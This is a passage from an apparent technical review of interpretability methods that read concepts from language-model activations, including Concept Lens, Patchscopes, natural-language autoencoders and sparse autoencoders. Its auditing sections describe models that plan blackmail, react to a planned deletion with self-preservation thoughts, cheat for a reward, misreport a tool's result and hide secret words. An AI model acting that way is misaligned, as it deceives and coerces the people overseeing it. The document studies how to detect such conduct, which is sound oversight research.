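The researchers also report several faults in the template lens. In early layers, it sometimes skips the intermediate step and shows the answer, perhaps because a template also picks up a word's associations. When the word that the model wrote next was on the list, it was among the lens's top ten in the last layer only 67% of the time. A few words kept appearing in readouts where they were irrelevant, and the researchers simply removed them. Each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to choose the list in advance.

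### Proposing phrases as they are needed

Gong and colleagues designed Concept Lens to avoid a fixed list by making a short list of candidate phrases for each activation and scoring them. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate step is "black hole". In layer 24, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth.

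Concept Lens treats the top 100 tokens in the J-lens readout as possible beginnings of a phrase and tries up to 60 of them. For each one, it gives the model the original prompt, a statement that the model will think of a concept while reading that prompt, and the token as the start of the concept. The model then completes the phrase, so "black" might become "black hole" or "black body". Phrases can have up to four tokens, and the method keeps at most 25 phrases per layer.

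To get a direction for each candidate, the method asks the model to remember the phrase and then continues with an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." It reads the activations over that sentence. Since the sentence is the same for every candidate, any differences must come from the phrase. The direction for a phrase C is

v_C = Σ_t α_t × (h_t(C) − μ_t)

where h_t(C) is the activation at position t of the sentence, and μ_t is the average at that position for a set of 300 single-token words. The weights α_t add up to one. They favour positions where the procedure best reproduces those words' J-lens directions. Because the model reads the phrase in order, "black hole" and "hole black" can get different vectors.

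The last step compares this direction with the activation being read, h_ℓ. Apart from a factor that is the same for every entry, the score is

score(C) = cos(norm(J_ℓ · v_C), norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

If v_C comes from a different layer, the method first finds a vector at layer ℓ with nearly the same effect on the last layer. It ranks phrases together with the model's ordinary tokens, so "black hole" is ranked against "black" and the rest of the vocabulary. The score ignores the probability the model assigned to the phrase when generating it as a candidate.

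### Finding the phrase and scoring it

The researchers tested Concept Lens on 2,400 prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt required an unspoken concept whose name took two to four tokens in every model. About 37% of the names were single written words, like "blackmail", and the rest had two to four words. A readout succeeded if the concept's exact name reached the top ten in any of the middle layers where the J-lens gives meaningful results.

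On average, Concept Lens succeeded on 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. The R-lens is a variant of the J-lens that traces the same effects through the model but treats some steps as partly or wholly fixed. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for eight models, describes the R-lens's main advantage as cleaner readings in early layers.

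The table gives the results for the J-lens version and the template lens.

| Model | Right phrase proposed | In the top ten | In the top ten when supplied | Template lens: in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2% | 44.3% | 91.9% | 19.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4% | 37.4% | 90.9% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% | 31.5% | 98.8% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.1% | 23.1% | 80.2% | 21.9% |
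| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4% | 46.5% | 83.3% | 23.5% |

The first column of results measures coverage, which is how often the right phrase is available to score. Coverage averaged 44% of prompts. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the same scoring method put it in the top ten for 80.2 to 98.8% of prompts, so most failures happened before scoring. Given the correct first token, the models completed the phrase correctly in 89.9% of cases. The phrase was therefore probably missing in most cases because its first token never entered the search or because the search dropped the phrase to stay within its limit.

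Coverage also explains most of the template lens's failures. For a fixed list, the overall success rate is the coverage multiplied by the success rate on phrases in the list. Gong and colleagues built their own template lens with 38,400 entries, which covered 25.7% of the prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranked 77.4% of the covered phrases in the top ten, and 0.257 × 0.774 gives the 19.9% in the table. This rate on covered phrases was higher in the other models, at up to 91%.

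The benchmark was difficult for a phrase list like the template lens's, which came from a version of WordNet. People, places and organisations made up 38% of the targets, and that version probably lacks many of their names. When the researchers added the missing phrases, the template lens succeeded on 74% of prompts on average, compared with 89% for Concept Lens with the J-lens. The comparison still isn't quite equal, because each phrase in the template lens competed with 38,400 others, while a phrase in Concept Lens competed with no more than 25.

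These success rates are also higher than a person inspecting a single activation should expect, because the benchmark counts the best result from 26 to 52 layers, depending on the model, and nobody knows in advance which layer will be best. At layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B alone, Concept Lens found the phrase for 1.1% of prompts with the J-lens and 2.8% with the R-lens. This is an unfavourable case, since layer 44 comes just before the layers where first tokens are easiest to read, but it shows how much the choice of layer matters.

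The wording of the prompt matters too. The researchers rewrote 1,518 of the prompts in three ways that asked for only the answer. The J-lens version succeeded on 43 to 56% of these in Gemma-3-12B, but on no more than about 4% in Qwen3-14B. The researchers suspect that Qwen3-14B doesn't consistently form the intermediate concept with these prompts, in which case a readout that fails to name it may be correct. The benchmark can't settle this because it establishes only which concept a prompt calls for, not which one the model used.

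### Reading the activation or guessing from the prompt?

Concept Lens shows the original prompt to the model when it proposes phrases. A model that sees a description of an object whose gravity traps light could suggest "black hole" without using the activation. To test this, the researchers had the models propose phrases from the prompt alone, then scored the phrases with the R-lens. The average success rate was 47%, compared with 54.5% when the R-lens supplied first tokens. In Qwen3.6-27B, using the prompt alone did better, at 53% against 40%.

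The scoring step has to separate phrases that the activation supports from those that merely fit the prompt. For phrases that the models had proposed without being given a clue, the researchers compared the R-lens scores with a ranking by how probable each phrase was as a continuation of the proposal prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the R-lens scores put the right phrase in the top ten 98% of the time, against 71% for the probability ranking. In the three largest models, the gap was only 2 to 4 percentage points, which may not mean much because R-lens scoring could succeed at any of dozens of layers, while the probability ranking was tried only once.

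Another experiment gives better evidence that the scores depend on the activation. The researchers took pairs of prompts containing the same kind of question about different concepts, pooled each pair's candidate phrases, and scored them against the activation from one prompt or the other. The right phrase ranked in the top ten 61 to 88% of the time with the matching activation, but only 1 to 11% of the time with the activation from the other prompt. The candidates and their directions were the same in both conditions, so a general preference for plausible phrases can't explain the difference.

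An activation from a prompt about gravity and trapped light may resemble the direction for "black hole" because the topics match, even if the model never identified the object. Ranking "black hole" against candidates from the same field, such as "neutron star" and "white dwarf", would be a stricter test than ranking it against a concept from an unrelated prompt. With the R-lens, the right phrase ranked first among phrases that the models had proposed themselves only 20 to 48% of the time, which suggests that the stricter test would be hard to pass. The top entry in a readout is therefore weak evidence of exactly which concept the model is representing.

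### Does the direction stand for the whole phrase?

A phrase such as "black hole" has no token of its own, so researchers have no independent direction to check v_C against. Gong and colleagues therefore used 500 words that are single tokens in all five models. They split each word in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", and derived a direction from the pieces. They then looked for its closest match among the 500 words' own J-lens directions.

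With this procedure, the original word came first in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, compared with 29 to 58% when using the first piece alone and 23 to 67% when averaging the two pieces. The procedure is therefore much better than averaging at preserving the identity of a word that the tokenizer has split.

As in the earlier experiments on artificially split words, these words normally appeared whole in the training data, so they are an easier test than the phrases Concept Lens is meant to find. A word can also rank first among 500 even if the direction derived for it is not very accurate. In a related test of the R-lens version on three models, nearly every word ranked in the top ten of the full vocabulary, but the median cosine similarity between the derived direction and the word's own direction was only 0.34 to 0.45.

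Pairs of phrases that begin with the same token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee", are closer to real use. The researchers found 37 such pairs in their benchmark. A pair passed if each phrase scored higher than the other on its own prompt. With the derived directions, 19 to 26 pairs passed, depending on the model. With guessing, about nine would pass, because both comparisons have to be correct.

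In Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the token directions passed for 18 of the 37 pairs, close to the 22 for Concept Lens. Averaging passed for only seven in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, so deriving a direction from the whole phrase had a much larger advantage there. Even the best result left 11 pairs unresolved.

### Someone still chooses the candidates

For the template lens, a person has to write a list. In Concept Lens, a model writes it, but people still decide that a phrase has at most four tokens, that it must start with a token near the top of the readout, and that only 25 candidates are kept. They also write the model's instruction, and asking for "a concept" steers the model toward some kinds of phrase.

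Template lists differ in which words and phrases they count as concepts. Gong and colleagues removed verb phrases, adjectives and adverbs from theirs. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B with 13,174 entries, and a longer version that adds 557 phrases, partly to fill gaps. Its entries include "ice cream" and "New Zealand", but also "what this means", which a dictionary would probably not list. That phrase resembles the Chinese tokens that appear when Qwen is processing what kind of text it has been given, and a list limited to nouns would leave it out.

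Making the list longer raises coverage, but with diminishing returns. In Gong and colleagues' benchmark, the most common 12,800 entries covered 10.8% of prompts, and three times as many covered 25.7%. Each added entry also takes more computing time and money. Gong and colleagues estimate that building a template lens of this size for Qwen3.6-27B takes 20 to 30 hours on a high-end graphics processor and costs $1,500 to $2,000 for access to the model that writes the passages. Concept Lens needs about six minutes of preparation once the J-lens exists, but then takes 4.4 seconds per prompt instead of about half a second.

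A longer list also gives wrong entries more chances to rank highly. Suppose one unrelated entry in 10,000 scores higher than the right phrase. About one wrong entry would then rank above it in a list of 12,700, and about 100 would in a list of a million. The right phrase would drop out of the top ten in the longer list, although neither the activation nor its direction had changed. Results for lists of different sizes are therefore hard to compare unless researchers also report how often wrong phrases rank highly.

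Near-synonyms such as "black hole", "black holes" and "collapsed star" could all score well for the same activation and take up three of the ten places. A benchmark that requires an exact match would count "collapsed star" as a miss, even though a person would see the same idea. Grouping similar directions would free some of the places, but someone would have to decide how similar two phrases must be to count as one concept. If the threshold were too loose, "black hole" and "neutron star" would merge.

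### Is the phrase one unit for the model?

Both the template lens and Concept Lens can produce a direction for almost any phrase. Claude can write passages that lead up to "ice cream" or "damp ice cream", and a model can remember either phrase while it reads about Paris. So finding a direction for a phrase is not evidence that the model normally treats the phrase as a unit.

A high score doesn't show that the model represents a phrase as a single unit, either. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to two versions of a puzzle about people's ages, one of which contradicted itself. For the contradictory version, the readout favoured "contradiction between the statements". This is useful because the answer gave no sign of a conflict. But few people would suppose that the model has an entry for those four words. It could represent a contradiction and, separately,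 that the text consists of statements, and the direction for the phrase would match both.

Swaps test whether a direction affects what the model does. Gong and colleagues removed the direction for a prompt's concept from the activations near the end of the prompt and added the direction for its partner prompt's concept. They counted a swap as clean if the partner's answer entered the model's top ten and the original answer left it. Concept Lens directions produced clean swaps in 16 to 59% of 2,400 trials, depending on the model and the lens. Adding random directions of the same strength produced them in less than 2%.

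Removing the original concept without adding another pushed the original answer out of the top ten in 57 to 70% of trials, but the partner's answer rarely appeared. This suggests that the model's answer depends on something the direction carries. The random directions were only added, never removed, so a further control should remove an unrelated concept that is also present in the activation.

A readout can be right even when a swap based on it fails. The template lens ranked most phrases on its list in the top ten, yet it produced clean swaps in only 1 to 10% of trials. Whitening may be part of the reason. In the example with two numbers, the word shifted the activation by (1, 0.5), but its template was (0.25, 2). The template detects the word well because it gives more weight to the second number, which is the more reliable clue. But adding the template mainly changes that second number,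 whereas the word mainly changed the first. Whitening can't be the whole explanation, because swaps with templates worked well in Claude, where Gurnee and colleagues used a different procedure.

Directions can also steer a model even when the logit lens cannot decode them. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found this for directions that represent tasks, made by averaging activations from worked examples in a prompt. Nadaf had instead expected the logit lens to fail wherever steering failed. To claim that a model uses a concept, a researcher therefore needs to test readout and steering separately.

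Even a phrase that passes both tests might work as a combination of related concepts. The direction for "black hole" probably includes some of "gravity", "star" and "light", and may include some of "event horizon". Any of these could produce the expected answer after a swap, just as information about Russia could explain the result for Tchaikovsky.

Researchers could narrow this down by subtracting whatever the directions for "black" and "hole" can reproduce, then swapping only the remainder. If the answer still changed, the phrase would contribute something beyond its two words. They could repeat the test with new phrases of the same form, such as "black shelf". If swapping the remainder changed answers for familiar phrases but not for new ones, that would suggest the model has learned something about those particular combinations. Phrases like "hot dog" would be especially useful because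 their separate words suggest the wrong answer. If swapping in "hot dog" made the model answer questions about sausages correctly without making answers about dogs more likely, the separate words would be a poor explanation for the change.

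## Do free-text or picture readouts remove the need to choose a unit?

A lens needs a list of entries, even if a model writes the list as it goes along. Several newer methods instead return a sentence, a paragraph or a picture, so in principle they can express "the user may be testing me" as easily as "photosynthesis". But researchers still choose a unit when they write the prompt, pick the training examples or limit the length of the text, and these choices are easier to overlook than a list. Free text also introduces a new problem. A language model can write a fluent description of almost anything, so a fluent readout may still be wrong.

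### Asking a model about its own activation

Earlier sections described how researchers used Patchscopes to make a model repeat a split word, but the method can also elicit other kinds of answer. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) inserts a saved activation at a placeholder such as "x" in a second prompt and lets the model write its answer. SelfIE (2024) also places activations in a new prompt for the model to interpret.

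The second prompt determines the kind of answer. A prompt that repeats tokens ("dog → dog; tree → tree; x") produces a token, and "The largest city in x" produces a city. To get descriptions, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote a prompt with three names, each followed by a short description. They used it to read the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the model Vicuna 13B.

| Layer | What the model described |
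|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title for female sovereigns and queens consort |
| 5 | A title for the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

This fits the other evidence that models assemble names at the last token over the first few layers, and a list of tokens would show it much less clearly. But the prompt called for an encyclopedia entry, and the model produced one at every layer, even those where it had not yet identified a person.

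The answer may also contain information that the activation lacks. If the saved activation encodes only "United States", the model can still recall New York when it completes "The largest city in x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information. In their comparison, Patchscopes clearly beat linear classifiers on six of 12 tasks. For example, it named a country's currency 51% of the time, compared with 18% for the classifier. Some of that advantage may come from facts the model recalled after the insertion.

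### Training a model to describe activations

Models can also learn to interpret activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activation oracles, which take an activation and answer questions about it in ordinary language. To train one, researchers need activations for which they know the right answers. They might tell a model to play a pirate, save one of its activations, and train the oracle to answer "a pirate" when asked what role the model is playing.

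Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that this restricts training to information that researchers can establish independently. The oracle learns to report the kinds of information those questions cover. Whether it can report anything else, including an unspoken plan, depends on how well it generalises.

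Their alternative, the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), needs no questions. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the average error

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstruction gives 0.2, the description explains 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75% of the variance.

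Nobody specifies in advance what counts as a concept for the NLA, so it comes closer than the other methods to finding its own units. But training from scratch was unstable and the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to each position. After this step, the NLA explained 30 to 40% of the variance, and further training raised the figure to 60 to 80%. The summaries were short paragraphs with topic headings, and the NLA kept writing in that style. Its basic unit, a topic in a paragraph, therefore came from Claude's way of summarising text. The steps of a calculation may not fit that format well.

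Someone also has to choose which token positions to read. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the transcripts auditors examine have hundreds to thousands of token positions, and one group read only eight, evenly spaced. Averaging activations from neighbouring positions covers more text with the same amount of compute, but the best number of positions to average depends on what the auditor is looking for.

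Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on two kinds of hidden information. In models trained to keep a word secret, the descriptions named the word mostly at the start of the reply, so averaging over more positions diluted it. When a model had invented a fact because one of its tools was broken, signs of this appeared throughout the invented passage, so averaging over more positions helped until the average extended beyond the passage. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding therefore can't know in advance how many positions to average over.

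### Does the description come from the activation?

NLA descriptions contain false statements. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for instance, they may mention a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually get the theme right, and that claims repeated at neighbouring positions are more likely to be true.

The training objective allows these errors. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Louis XIV" whenever an activation concerns French royalty. The reconstructor is trained at the same time, so it can learn to turn "Louis XIV" into the vector for French royalty in general. The reconstruction would then be accurate even when the input text never mentioned Louis XIV. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general point that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation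 and still be wrong about what the activation does.

In an early result by Chalnev, cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, descriptions from a similar system identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear classifiers did better than the system at classifying the same activations. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that NLA training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Better reconstruction therefore does not guarantee a more truthful description.

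The descriptions do contain some accurate information, though. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about the writers of texts, such as their native language or the period in which they wrote. They gave it either the text itself or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text.

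Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description is causally connected to what a model does. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the NLA described a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the description's references to a rabbit with references to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activation. About half the time, the edit changed the rhyme as intended, with "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. This result supports the main theme of the description, but not every sentence in it.

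Even an accurate description may reveal little about which units the model uses. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used NLAs to describe activations composed by analogy, such as "Paris minus France plus Italy". The descriptions mostly named the target (Rome in this example) and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. A reader couldn't tell from such a description whether the activation was built from several parts or represented a single stored concept.

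### The purple broccoli

A model's own associations can also override the activation it is supposed to describe. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this for Patchscopes in *Faithful-Patchscopes*. They gave models sentences such as "Here is a purple broccoli", saved the activation at "broccoli", and inserted it into the question "The color of x is green or purple?" They then counted how often the model gave the colour from the sentence. They also asked the question with the order of the colours reversed, in case the model favoured one position.

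Faithfulness was 18.84% lower on average for items with a strongly expected colour than for items without one. For the strongly expected colours, the four models gave the stated colour 23 to 48% of the time. The rate fell to between 5 and 18% when the prompt gave examples and let the model complete the answer freely. Some of that drop may reflect the wider choice of words, but removing the fixed options didn't make the readings more reliable.

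Their remedy, BALOR, also asks the question about the ordinary word "broccoli", without the saved activation, to measure what the model expects. It then adjusts the score of each possible next token:

new score = (1 + α) × score with the activation − α × score with the ordinary word

Suppose "green" scores 5 and "purple" 4 with the activation, and 6 and 3 with the ordinary word. If α is 1, the new scores are 4 for "green" and 5 for "purple", so the answer changes to "purple", the colour in the sentence. In the main version of the method, this adjustment raised the rate of correct colours to between 49 and 73%.

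In this test, the stated colour was always the less expected one, so a method that only pushed answers away from the expected colour would also have done well. In the example, an activation that represented broccoli only faintly might also score 5 and 4, and BALOR would then output "purple" even though nothing in the activation indicated that colour. Including sentences about green broccoli would show whether BALOR recovers the stated colour or only avoids the expected one.

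Other remedies change how the NLA learns. Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA predicts the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single best guess. "A French king" and "Louis XIV" might have the same average activation, but the first should fit a wider range. Standard training would reward the two descriptions equally, while Flow-NLA can distinguish them. In three families of models, Flow-NLA kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of invented details.

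Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones during the last 50 rounds of training. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, but when they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could also assess only claims it could check against the text, which excluded statements such as "the model suspects a test", the kind of claim an auditor most needs to trust.

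### Fitting phrases to the activation

Concept Lens, from the previous section, scores each proposed phrase against the activation to guard against invented content. The oracle lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applies a similar idea to longer phrases.

Gurnee and colleagues first trained a reconstructor to turn any phrase into the direction that the template lens would give it. They then froze the reconstructor and trained a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases of a set length whose directions together come close to the activation:

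h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_K v_K, with every c at least zero

Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 1), and the oracle proposes "blackmail him" with the direction (1, 0, 0), "his affair" with (0, 1, 0) and "a birthday party" with (0, 0, −1). If amounts can't be negative, the best fit uses 3 of the first direction, 4 of the second and none of the third, which would need −1. This fit captures 25 of the 26 units of squared length, or about 96%.

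Because the reconstructor is frozen, it can't learn to treat "Louis XIV" as a code for French royalty, so Gurnee and colleagues expect fewer invented details than with an NLA. The drawback is a looser fit. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens explained an average of 31% of the variance, measured after the same kind of whitening that the template lens uses. The NLA figures are higher but use a different measure of variance, so the two aren't directly comparable. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the oracle lens captures only what the model could put into words, while an NLA is meant to reproduce the whole activation. The unexplained variance could also include ideas that the oracle failed to propose.

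Longer phrases let the lens express more. In the blackmail test, where the J-lens returned "black", the four-token phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". These connect words that a token list leaves separate, but they are incomplete. With sixteen tokens, the lens returned "blackmail or expose his personal life to make him change his behavior", which also includes the purpose of the blackmail.

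Longer phrases also show more clearly that the readouts contain two kinds of content. At most positions, the phrases predict the text that comes next. At full stops, line breaks and similar positions, they often comment on the situation. For example, at the time stamp of an email announcing that the company would wipe the AI system, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let the model continue from the same position, it wrote only the expected text, such as "2 hours ago".

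A longer phrase is harder to verify, however, because the method gives the whole phrase one direction and one amount. "Blackmail" might account for almost all of the fit while "to make him change his behavior" adds nothing. Researchers could check this by refitting the phrase without its last part. Four-token phrases leave less room for such unsupported additions.

### Token lists against free text in an audit

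Gurnee and colleagues compared free text with token lists in a small auditing test. An automated investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, assessed 18 claims about what the model in six transcripts had been thinking. It could request readouts at any position, either as NLA descriptions or as the top 25 J-lens tokens from one layer. Another model scored the investigator's work out of ten, half for the answer and half for the evidence.

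The token lists did as well as free text, or slightly better, on four transcripts. In one the model recognised a test, in another it planned a rhyme, in a third it misreported a calculator's result, and in the fourth it kept writing an answer it had recognised as wrong. Token lists did worse on the other two, scoring 4.5 against free text's 10.0 for a transcript about cheating for a reward and 6.0 against 9.9 for one in which the model switched to Russian.

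The cheating case shows that an unstructured list of words can leave out information needed to judge a claim. One claim was about whether the model noticed that its answer had achieved a hidden goal, and whether it suspected a test. The J-lens returned "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which fit the situation but don't show who wanted what or whether the model had succeeded. The investigator called the evidence inconclusive.

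The comparison favoured free text because the correct answers came from the NLA study. The NLA's mistakes could therefore count as correct, and the claims were unlikely to include anything that only the J-lens could detect. This makes the four equal results more impressive for the J-lens and the two gaps harder to interpret.

There is some independent evidence in the Russian case, where the NLA's output indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian before it read "vodka". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so "vodka" wasn't necessary. They also found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in other languages. These findings support the NLA's general account of the behaviour, but they don't show when the model first represented the user as Russian.

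### Drawing the concept

With models that can draw, researchers can read a concept without naming it. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) asked such models "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" The models answered "Africa" without mentioning an elephant. The researchers then took the activation at "animal", adjusted its average and scale to suit another layer, and inserted it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The models drew an elephant.

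They repeated this with 16 similar questions. Each model drew three pictures per activation, and a reading succeeded if three other models, by majority vote, recognised the object in at least two of them. For comparison, a text lens succeeded if the first token of the object's name was among its top ten tokens. The table counts only questions that the model answered correctly without naming the object. The text lens is the J-lens for the first three models and the logit lens for HunyuanImage-3.0.

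| Model | Pictures, last word of the description | Text lens, same activations | Pictures, best later token | Text lens, best later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 10 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Show-o2 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 8 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

At the end of the description ("animal" in the example), pictures revealed the object far more often than text did. In a separate test with three of the models, inserting the activation produced the right object in 33 of 104 cases, while inserting the plain word without its activation did so in only 3, so the models weren't just drawing a typical animal.

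A missing vocabulary entry can't explain the gap, because the text lens needed only the first token of a name, and every name has one. The activation apparently contained information that led to an elephant, but in a form that didn't yet match the direction for saying "elephant".

The choice of layer probably contributed. The first two columns of results come from layer 8 of 28 in BAGEL and layer 9 of 32 in HunyuanImage-3.0, and J-lens readings that early in Claude were mostly noise. In Show-o2 they come from the last layer, where a text lens tends to predict the next token. The J-lens did best in SenseNova-U1, the only model the researchers read near the middle.

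The drawing method, like Patchscopes, also has the advantage that the model keeps computing after the activation is inserted. If the activation at "animal" encoded only "biggest" and "lives on land", the model could work out that the animal is an elephant while drawing. A fairer comparison would insert the same activation into a text prompt that asks the model to name the object. If text then did as well, the drawing method's advantage would come from the extra computation rather than the picture.

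A picture doesn't depend on English or on how a tokenizer splits a word, but "a photo of a thing" still has to show a visible object. There is no obvious way to draw "plus seven" or a contradiction between two statements. The drawing must also have colours and a background, whether or not the activation specified them. The judges turned each picture back into words by choosing from a short list of possible subjects. Braun and colleagues caution that a failed drawing doesn't show that the information is missing.

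The number of placeholders also matters. The researchers used a text about a car that someone had painted red, and tried to draw the car in the right colour from the activation at "it". With one placeholder, this failed for every new object they tested. When they added a second placeholder for the activation at "red", Show-o2 drew both the object and its colour correctly for five of eight objects.

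## Do features learned from activations supply a natural unit?

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from activations alone, so it needs no list of entries or prompt. If it learned the same directions however researchers trained it, there would be good reason to consider them the model's own units.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation. They can do this by letting the directions for different concepts overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. A single number in the activation then responds to many unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit. Tokens have a similar problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of "Socrates" in a syllogism about mortality. The token is a name, the subject of a premise and a variable in an argument, so knowing that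 the model relied on it doesn't show which role mattered.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of strengths, f₁ to f_m, none of them negative. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each d is the direction of one feature, and b is a fixed vector. The number of features, m, is the dictionary size, and it is usually much larger than the number of numbers in an activation. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the average of

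L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions instead allow a fixed number of active features. In the dictionaries discussed below, about 40 features out of hundreds or thousands are typically active at a time.

The penalty reflects an assumption that any piece of text involves only a few of the concepts a model represents. If so, the shortest accurate description of an activation should pick out those concepts. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a person or another model what those texts have in common. Researchers also choose the dictionary size and the penalty, and both affect the features. The units can still seem to come from the model alone, because no word list limits which directions the dictionary can contain.

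### Split features and features with holes

Larger dictionaries often divide a smaller dictionary's feature into several, an effect called feature splitting. One early dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a dictionary with separate features for words beginning with a capital "L" and a small "l". They don't consider this a serious problem, since both features are easy to recognise and either level of detail may be useful. But it means that "begins with L" is one unit or two depending on the dictionary.

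Feature absorption is harder to notice. In a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most tokens beginning with S, so a researcher would label it "starts with S". It was inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word. A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the right first letter far more than switching off any other feature. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part, so the "short" feature had absorbed the information about the letter.

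The penalty on active features favors leaving the "starts with S" feature silent on "short". Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and everything else about "short" as (0, 1), so the activation for "short" is (1, 1). Two separate features can rebuild this activation exactly, but both have to be active. A "short" feature with the direction (1, 1) can rebuild it alone. If each active feature adds 0.1 to the loss, using only the "short" feature lowers the loss from 0.2 to 0.1.

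Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data made from four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the learned version of the broader feature failed to activate whenever the narrower one was present. They also found absorption in every dictionary they tested on real language models, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

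A safety team that monitors a feature labelled "deception" could miss kinds of deception that more specific features have absorbed. The label would look right on every example the team inspected, because those examples come from texts where the feature is active.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough dictionary would find the right units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks into smaller ones).

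To test completeness, they trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, which they call stitching. They classed a feature from the larger dictionary as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. Adding novel features usually improved the reconstruction. Adding the other features usually made it worse, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice, so they used those features to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

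Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them to the smallest dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. One was a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest match had a similarity of only about 0.3. The number of features counted as novel depends on the similarity threshold, which the researchers chose after exploring the data and set at 0.4 for Gemma 2. But whatever the threshold, the improvement in reconstruction shows that the smaller dictionary had missed something.

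Some features in larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those features. The sparsity penalty can produce combinations too. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, six features are enough, but a blue square needs two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one for a blue square, so it scores better on sparsity even though "blue square" is not a unit in the model.

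Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had to rebuild 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304 smaller parts, using about four for each.

| Feature | Some of its parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, words starting with a capital "E" |
| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with "R" |
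| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

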